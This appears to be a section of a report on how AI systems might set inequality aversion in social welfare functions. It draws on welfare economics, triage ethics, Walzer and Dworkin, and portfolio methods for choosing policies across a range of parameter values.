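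Surveys could still provide some evidence about ethics if people answered after learning the arguments and seeing what their answers imply. Costa-Font and Cowell describe an English study that tried this with two online lessons on health inequality, a video presenting opposing views and a spreadsheet showing people the trade-offs their answers implied. After the lessons, people still valued a health gain for the poorest fifth of the population 2.6 or 7 times as much as the same gain for the richest fifth. The lessons therefore didn't remove the preference for helping the worse-off, but the size of that preference remained very uncertain.

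## Whether one value can hold in every context

Survey estimates of alpha range from below 0.5 to above 3, depending on the good and how researchers ask about it. A developer who picks one number and uses it everywhere assumes that alpha is the same at every level of welfare, for every good, and in every role an AI system plays. Any one of these assumptions could be wrong even if the others hold. Someone might think, for example, that a hospital's system and a school's system should share one alpha, but that both should give less weight to inequality in an emergency.

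### When two services weigh the same people differently

The main argument for a single value is that using several can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two public services affect the same two people, who have utilities of 40 and 10. Service A uses alpha = 0 and weights them equally. Service B uses alpha = 1, which gives the person with a utility of 10 about four times the weight of the other.

| | Richer person | Poorer person | Why the service goes ahead |
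|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 | 10 | |
| After service A acts | 41.1 | 9 | A gain of 1.1 outweighs a loss of 1 |
| After service B acts | 38.1 | 9.9 | 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 outweighs a loss of 3 |

Each service improves the outcome by its own standard, yet both people end up with less than they had. If the same opportunities kept coming up, the services would take them six times before B refused, leaving the two people with 28.6 and 9.4.

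Both people can lose with other numbers too. Service A accepts any trade that gives the richer person more than 1 unit for each unit the poorer one loses. Service B accepts any trade that gives the poorer person more than about a quarter of a unit for each unit the richer one loses. Both people can lose whenever these two rates of gain per unit lost multiply to less than 1, and here the product is 1.1 × 0.3 = 0.33. If both services gave the poorer person the same weight w, A would accept only rates above w and B only rates above 1/w. The product would then always exceed 1, so the two people could never both lose.

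Judging decisions one at a time can also waste utility, even when every decision uses the same alpha. In this example, both services know each person's full total, and the loss comes entirely from the difference in weights.

The argument applies only if both services affect the same people, measure utility in the same units, and involve trades of this kind. It is a weak objection to a developer who uses one alpha for bus timetables in Leeds and another for school places in Lagos, but a much stronger one to a general-purpose assistant that changes its weights whenever a user changes the subject.

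### One alpha can look like several

A developer who accepts this argument may still need different numbers for different goods. As with money, extra units of a good are often worth less to people who already have a lot of it. If marginal utility is proportional to y^(−η), where y is the amount a person has and η is at least 0 and below 1, the coefficient for the good combines this effect with alpha:

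coefficient on the good = η + α(1−η).

The median alpha in the British life-satisfaction survey was 0.48. With that alpha, the coefficient is 0.48 when η = 0 and 0.74 when η = 0.5. Two researchers who study different goods could report these two figures even if their respondents have the same view about inequality in utility.

Using the same coefficient for both goods would therefore be a mistake. Suppose η is 0 for years of healthy life and 0.5 for money, and a developer applies 0.48 to both. This gives an alpha of 0.48 for health but −0.04 for money, which is slightly less egalitarian than the plain sum, so the developer has unintentionally created services A and B.

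The conversion depends on knowing η quite accurately. Someone who observes 0.74 will infer an alpha of 0.13 if they believe η is 0.7, but 0.48 if they believe it is 0.5.

It also can't explain the whole spread of estimates. If alpha and η are both below 1, the coefficient is too, so an alpha of 0.48 can't produce the 3.27 that Canadian respondents' choices about income implied. With an η of 0.5, a coefficient of 3.27 would require an alpha of about 5.5.

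Some of the remaining gap probably comes from how researchers describe the choice. In *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2024) point out that the same coefficient can sound extreme or moderate depending on the example. At a value of 2, it is worth taking almost 4 units from someone to give 1 unit to a person with half as much, which wastes nearly three quarters of the transfer. But at the same value, the distributions (6, 3) and (4, 4) are equally good, and moving from (6, 3) to (4, 4) wastes only half of what the better-off person gives up. People who reject the coefficient after seeing the first example could easily accept it after seeing the second.

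Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose another question: if two people start equally well off, how far may one fall so that the other can gain without limit? If alpha is above 1, that person may fall to 2^(1/(1−α)) of the starting level. Otherwise, they may fall all the way to zero. If two people can gain without limit instead of one, the 2 becomes a 3.

| Alpha | Share protected against one person's gains | Share protected against two people's gains |
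|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 71% | 58% |

They consider it hard to defend taking everything from one person to make another a billionaire, and they expect people to choose higher values of alpha when asked about this than when asked about wasteful transfers. Their argument concerns income, which has no ceiling. On a life-satisfaction scale that stops at 10, an alpha of 0.48 would let one person fall from 5 to about 1.7 so that another could rise from 5 to 10, which is still harsh but much less so than losing everything.

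### Whether aversion should change with the level of welfare

A constant coefficient protects the same share of income at every level. At a value of 2, a person on £20,000 could lose half of it for the sake of someone else's enormous gain, and so could a person on £200,000. Fleurbaey and Zambrano think poorer people deserve a larger protected share, so they suggest the function

W = Σ [ln(y_i/c)]^(1−α) / (1−α),

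where c is a minimum income that society chooses. Suppose c is £5,000 and alpha is 2. The function then protects £6,000 of an income of £7,200 (83 percent), £10,000 of £20,000 (50 percent), and £20,000 of £80,000 (25 percent). It can't be used if anyone has less than c, which is awkward for a rule meant to protect the poor.

This is the isoelastic function with ln(y/c) as each person's utility. Someone who thinks utility is the logarithm of income divided by a minimum c can therefore use a single alpha, even though their aversion to inequality, measured in income, weakens as people get richer. We can't say whether alpha is the same at every level until we choose a scale for utility.

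Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, argue that inequality aversion should vary even when the scale is fixed. Their main example of a scale is survival probability, and their motivation is triage. Hospitals often treat the sickest patients first in normal times, but in an emergency they favour the patients most likely to survive. New York's 2015 guidelines for allocating ventilators in a pandemic made saving the most lives the primary goal. After Hurricane Katrina cut off a New Orleans hospital in 2005, staff evacuated patients who could walk first and the critically ill last.

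Other policies have done the opposite. When Indonesia's economy shrank by more than 13 percent during the Asian financial crisis, the government gave scholarships to the poorest students and grants to schools in the poorest districts. American pandemic aid in 2021 prohibited districts from cutting spending per pupil faster in high-poverty schools than in their other schools.

Echenique and colleagues describe the two patterns with a pair of axioms. Let x be any outcome and c an outcome in which everyone has the same utility.

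- *Increasing inequality aversion*: if x is better than c, it remains better when we multiply every utility in both outcomes by the same number between 0 and 1. Aversion to inequality may therefore rise with welfare but not fall, as in triage.
- *Decreasing inequality aversion*: if x is better than c, it remains better when we multiply every utility in both by the same number above 1. Here aversion may fall as welfare rises, as in the education policies.

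As an example of the second pattern, they suggest that two incomes of $50,000 may be better than incomes of $95,000 and $25,000, but that two incomes of $100,000 may be worse than incomes of $190,000 and $50,000. The second comparison doubles every income in the first, so no isoelastic function of income fits both judgments.

Holding both axioms is equivalent to homotheticity. Together they imply that rescaling never changes whether x is better than an equal outcome, so doubling everyone's utility must exactly double the equally distributed equivalent. We can rank any two outcomes by their equivalents, so rescaling can't change their ranking either. A developer who rejects homotheticity can still keep one of the axioms. The Kolm-Pollak function with a fixed kappa satisfies the first, and Fleurbaey and Zambrano's function of income satisfies the second. Both functions are sums with one term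 per person.

### A rule that depends on its own result

In triage, however, the relevant condition is how well off the whole population is, rather than each person. Echenique and colleagues show that the obvious rule, which uses the plain average below a threshold and maximin above it, can contradict itself.

Suppose a hospital has one ventilator and two patients, whose chances of survival without it are 0.1 and 0.5. The ventilator doubles either patient's chance. The hospital uses crisis rules when welfare is below 0.4 and normal rules otherwise. Crisis rules measure welfare by the average chance, so the stronger patient gets the ventilator. Welfare is then 0.55, which means normal rules should apply. Normal rules measure welfare by the lowest chance, so the weaker patient gets the ventilator. Welfare is then 0.2, which means crisis rules should apply.

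If the threshold works in the opposite direction, an outcome scores its minimum until the worst-off person passes the threshold, and its average after that. This rule always gives a consistent answer because the average is never below the minimum. Its drawback is that scores jump at the threshold. With a threshold of 3, (9, 3) scores 3 and (9, 3.01) scores about 6.

For triage, Echenique and colleagues replace the threshold with a gradual shift. In their simplest version, the welfare v of an outcome has to satisfy

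v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum.

The level of welfare determines how much weight the minimum gets, and the resulting score has to equal that same level. As v rises, the left side grows and the right side never does, so exactly one value fits:

v = average / (1 + average − minimum).

Dividing the utilities in the running example by 10 puts them on a scale from 0 to 1. The outcome (0.9, 0.1) then scores 0.357, less than the 0.4 for (0.4, 0.4). Halving all four utilities reverses the ranking, with the unequal outcome scoring 0.208 and the equal one 0.2. The rule therefore becomes more utilitarian as everyone becomes worse off.

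Echenique and colleagues apply this formula to a large population with the same survival chances as the two patients. Suppose there are enough ventilators for half the patients. The "fair" policy treats vulnerable patients first and gives the remaining ventilators to stronger ones. The "efficient" policy treats stronger patients first because each gains more.

| Share of patients who are vulnerable | Policy | Average chance of survival | Lowest chance | Welfare |
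|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Fair | 0.67 | 0.2 | 0.456 |
| 10% | Efficient | 0.71 | 0.1 | 0.441 |
| 30% | Fair | 0.51 | 0.2 | 0.389 |
| 30% | Efficient | 0.63 | 0.1 | 0.412 |

The fair policy wins when 10 percent are vulnerable, and the efficient one wins when 30 percent are. The switch happens at 18.75 percent, but would be at about 16 percent if there were ventilators for only 30 percent of patients.

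A rule with fixed weights can produce this apparent change of ethics in a crisis. If the minimum always gets 43 percent of the weight and the average gets the rest, the fair policy scores higher in the first case and the efficient one in the second. The fair policy raises the minimum from 0.1 to 0.2 however many vulnerable patients there are, and it lowers average survival more as their number grows. But once vulnerable patients outnumber ventilators, treating nearly all of them doesn't raise the minimum, so the efficient policy always scores higher, which seems a poor reason to stop giving them priority.

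For a fixed alpha, the isoelastic function never switches which patient it favours in this model. A ventilator moves a vulnerable patient from 0.1 to 0.2 or a stronger one from 0.5 to 1, a doubling in either case. The function therefore favours the vulnerable patient when alpha is above 1 and the stronger one when alpha is below 1. Nash welfare, the case where alpha equals 1, ranks the two options equally.

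The real policies are also weak evidence that aversion to inequality changes between contexts. When a hospital has spare capacity, treating the sickest first may only make other patients wait, but in a pandemic several people may die for each one it saves. A doctor with a constant alpha could therefore support the policy when there is spare capacity and oppose it in a pandemic. A scholarship probably did the most good for Indonesian children who would otherwise have left school, so even a utilitarian could have favoured them.

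### Why this kind of variation is consistent

The rule of Echenique and colleagues avoids the problem of services A and B. It gives every outcome one score, which rises whenever everyone gains. If each decision in a series raises the score, the final outcome scores higher than the first, so it can't be worse for everybody. Services A and B had no common score, and the ranking of the same outcomes changed depending on which service was deciding.

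Letting weights depend on the outcome isn't enough by itself, because the score can fall even when everyone is better off. Suppose we used the average, instead of v, as the weight on the minimum. With nine people at 0.9 and one at 0, the score would be 0.154. If the nine rose to 1 and the tenth to 0.01, the score would fall to 0.098 because the higher average shifts weight to the minimum. The self-referential formula gives 0.448 and 0.476, so it ranks the two outcomes correctly.

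The protection also disappears if each system calculates welfare from only the part of people's lives it deals with. A hospital in crisis and a school in normal times would then give the same family different weights, as services A and B did.

Another drawback is the loss of separability. Suppose a third person has the same utility whichever option we choose. If that utility is 0.4, the rule ranks (0.4, 0.4) above (0.9, 0.1). If it is 0.1, the ranking reverses, because the minimum is then 0.1 under both options. The system therefore needs information about the utilities of people its decision doesn't affect. A health ministry may be able to get that information in a pandemic, but a chatbot can't.

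### Different principles for different goods

The political philosopher Michael Walzer rejects the search for one formula. In *Spheres of Justice* (1983), he argues that the right way to distribute a good depends on what it means to the members of a society. Ronald Dworkin's review in The New York Review of Books summarises Walzer as holding that, in American society, medicine should go to those who need it, honours to those who deserve them, higher education to the talented, and wealth to those with skill and luck in the market. Success in one of these spheres must not bring power in another, so a rich person may own a yacht but may not buy votes. Walzer thinks that if these boundaries hold, nobody has to compare people's overall positions.

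*Fairness in Machine Learning* (2017) also considers whether one egalitarian calculation should cover algorithms in every social context. It suggests that equality of opportunity may suit models used in economic life.

Walzer's view doesn't support a different alpha for each good, because talent and desert aren't utilities. An AI system that marks exams shouldn't raise a student's mark because the student is unhappy, whatever the value of alpha. Defenders of a welfare function can reply that accurate marks are useful to everyone, so maximizing the function leads to a marking rule that ignores students' utilities. This reply works well for exams but is less convincing for punishment, since most people think it is wrong to convict an innocent person even when doing so would increase welfare.

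Dworkin mainly objects that people don't share the understandings Walzer relies on. American medical care is partly public and partly for sale, and Americans disagree about how far need should determine who gets it. Money also crosses into politics, mostly by buying television time, and people dispute whether limits on campaign spending protect elections or violate free speech. Dworkin adds that tying justice to convention would make a caste system just wherever tradition accepts it.

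In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Walzer answered that people can disagree about how to interpret principles they share, as judges do in hard cases, and that some interpretations are better than others. He thought social critics usually work the same way, by showing that a society's distribution of a good conflicts with what the good means to its members. Dworkin replied that several interpretations may fit the same mixed record equally well. Choosing among them then requires a view about what justice demands, and that view can't come from convention.

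Dworkin's argument seems stronger where people disagree, as they do on most questions that developers would want the theory to settle. A developer can't learn how medical appointments should be allocated just by studying how a country allocates them now. But his objection doesn't restore a single formula for utility either. The general principles he prefers allow inequalities that result from people's own choices, so they also depend on more than how well off people are.

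Services A and B are also a problem for Walzer's theory. If both people would rather return to their starting positions, telling them that each service followed the principle for its own sphere doesn't help them much. Still, societies sometimes accept such losses for good reasons. For example, a ban on selling votes blocks deals that both buyer and seller want, because those deals would harm everyone else.

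### What a role changes

The role-specific standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour raise a similar issue because they can differ widely. A tutor for a whole class might spend more time on weaker students, but a system that negotiates rent for a tenant would fail in its role if it gave the landlord's interests equal weight.

This shows that a role can change whose interests a system promotes, but not that a unit of utility is worth more in one role than in another. Developers could use a single alpha to decide which roles should exist, and then let each system follow the rules of its role. For example, an arrangement that allows loyal negotiators may be good for everyone if tenants and landlords both have one, but it could score worse under an inequality-averse evaluation if only landlords can afford one.

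Some variation can't be defended this way. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) tested 20 language models in a simulation where each model distributed tasks among a community, trading total productivity against equality. Most of the models favoured productivity even when this led to severe inequality. Limits on answer length and attempts at social influence easily changed how they allocated tasks, though inequality doesn't matter less because an answer has to be short. Newer models may behave differently. Developers who leave alpha implicit should test for such shifts in allocation.

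### Choosing a rule in practice

The simplest option is to fix one alpha for utility and derive a separate coefficient for each good from it, so that other people can check and criticise the choice. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which studies when generative AI tools should answer and when they should ask the user a question, treats the parameter as a setting that can express different ethical or policy priorities. However, a published alpha means little without the utility scale, because adding a constant to everyone's utility changes how averse to inequality the rule is.

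A rule that depends on welfare suits an institution that can observe the whole population and expects emergencies. It requires more decisions than a fixed alpha, since someone has to choose how quickly the weights shift and in which direction. People who agree that a crisis should change the weights may disagree about the direction.

Separate values for separate domains are easier to agree on politically, and they do little damage when the domains affect different people. Where domains overlap, developers can calculate the relative weights each system gives the same people. If one system weights a poor household and a rich one equally and another gives the poor household four times the weight, the two systems can make trades that together leave both households worse off.

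Developers can also avoid choosing a value by looking for decisions that are best throughout a plausible range. For example, (4, 4) is better than (9, 1) at every value from 0.6 to 3, but neither is better at every value from 0.3 to 3. Checking only the ends of the range can miss a change in the ranking, because the ranking of two uneven outcomes, such as (2, 2, 9) and (1.9, 5, 5), can switch twice as the value rises.

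Such agreement may be uncommon. Wienand and colleagues compared American regions and generations using a range of values for aversion to unequal opportunity. They rarely found a clear ranking, even across a small part of that range. For example, children's incomes depended much more on their parents' incomes in the generation born in the 1960s than in the one born in the 1950s, but social welfare did not fall correspondingly when aversion was low but plausible.

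When no single decision is best for every alpha, developers can use a portfolio of policies like the one Shapira and colleagues describe. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for building one. For every alpha from 0 to the maximin limit, the portfolio must contain a policy whose equally distributed equivalent is at least a chosen share, such as 90 percent, of the best available.

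1. Start at a high alpha and find the best policy there. With 12 groups of people, an alpha of about 25 is high enough for this policy to meet the 90 percent standard at every higher value too.
2. Lower alpha for as long as the policy is sure to meet the standard. The method doesn't have to check every value, because a policy's equally distributed equivalent never falls as alpha falls. If the policy's score at the top of an interval is at least 90 percent of the best score at the bottom, it meets the standard everywhere in between.
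3. Find the best policy at the point where this guarantee runs out, add it to the set, and continue down to alpha = 0.

If the only options are (9, 1) and (4, 4), choosing (4, 4) achieves at least 80 percent of the best score at every alpha, because it always scores 4 and the best score is never above 5. Choosing (9, 1) guarantees only 25 percent.

Kim and colleagues proved that the required number of policies grows at most in proportion to ln R / ln(1/a), where R is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest and a is the guaranteed share. The number of people doesn't affect this limit. Raising the guarantee from 80 to 90 percent roughly doubles the limit.

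They tested the method on simulated disaster relief for 12 groups of neighbourhoods and on a programme in which the Indian charity ARMMAN sends automated health messages to mothers. ARMMAN's health workers can phone only some of the mothers each week. For each set, the table shows the lowest share of the best available welfare that it achieved at any alpha.

| Policies in the set | Disaster relief | Health calls |
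|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 92% |
| 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 98% |
| 5, chosen at random | 63% | 64% |

These figures also show that alpha matters more in some settings than in others. For the health calls, a single policy came within 8 percent of the best at every alpha, so debating the right value would have gained little. In disaster relief, a single policy could fall short of the best by 29 percent. The comparison covers only policies that the researchers had already trained, and a wider search might find larger differences. Results were less consistent in a third test, a simulated taxi service, where a set of eight policies did worse than a set of three. Kim and colleagues attribute this to randomness in training.

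A system that learns people's utilities as it goes can also keep alpha adjustable. Pardeshi and colleagues estimate a range for each person's average utility and convert these into a range for welfare. This works for any welfare function that never falls when someone's utility rises. If one person's utility is between 8 and 10 and another's is between 0.8 and 1.2, their geometric mean is between about 2.5 and 3.5, and their average is between 4.4 and 5.6. Changing alpha therefore only requires repeating the calculation, without asking everyone again.

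Someone still has to pick a policy from the set, and policies with similar scores can treat particular people very differently. In the health programme, staff could compare three policies by how much each helped mothers of different ages and education levels, which is probably easier to discuss than a value of alpha. But they would need to choose together, because if two offices that serve the same mothers picked different policies, they could end up like services A and B.
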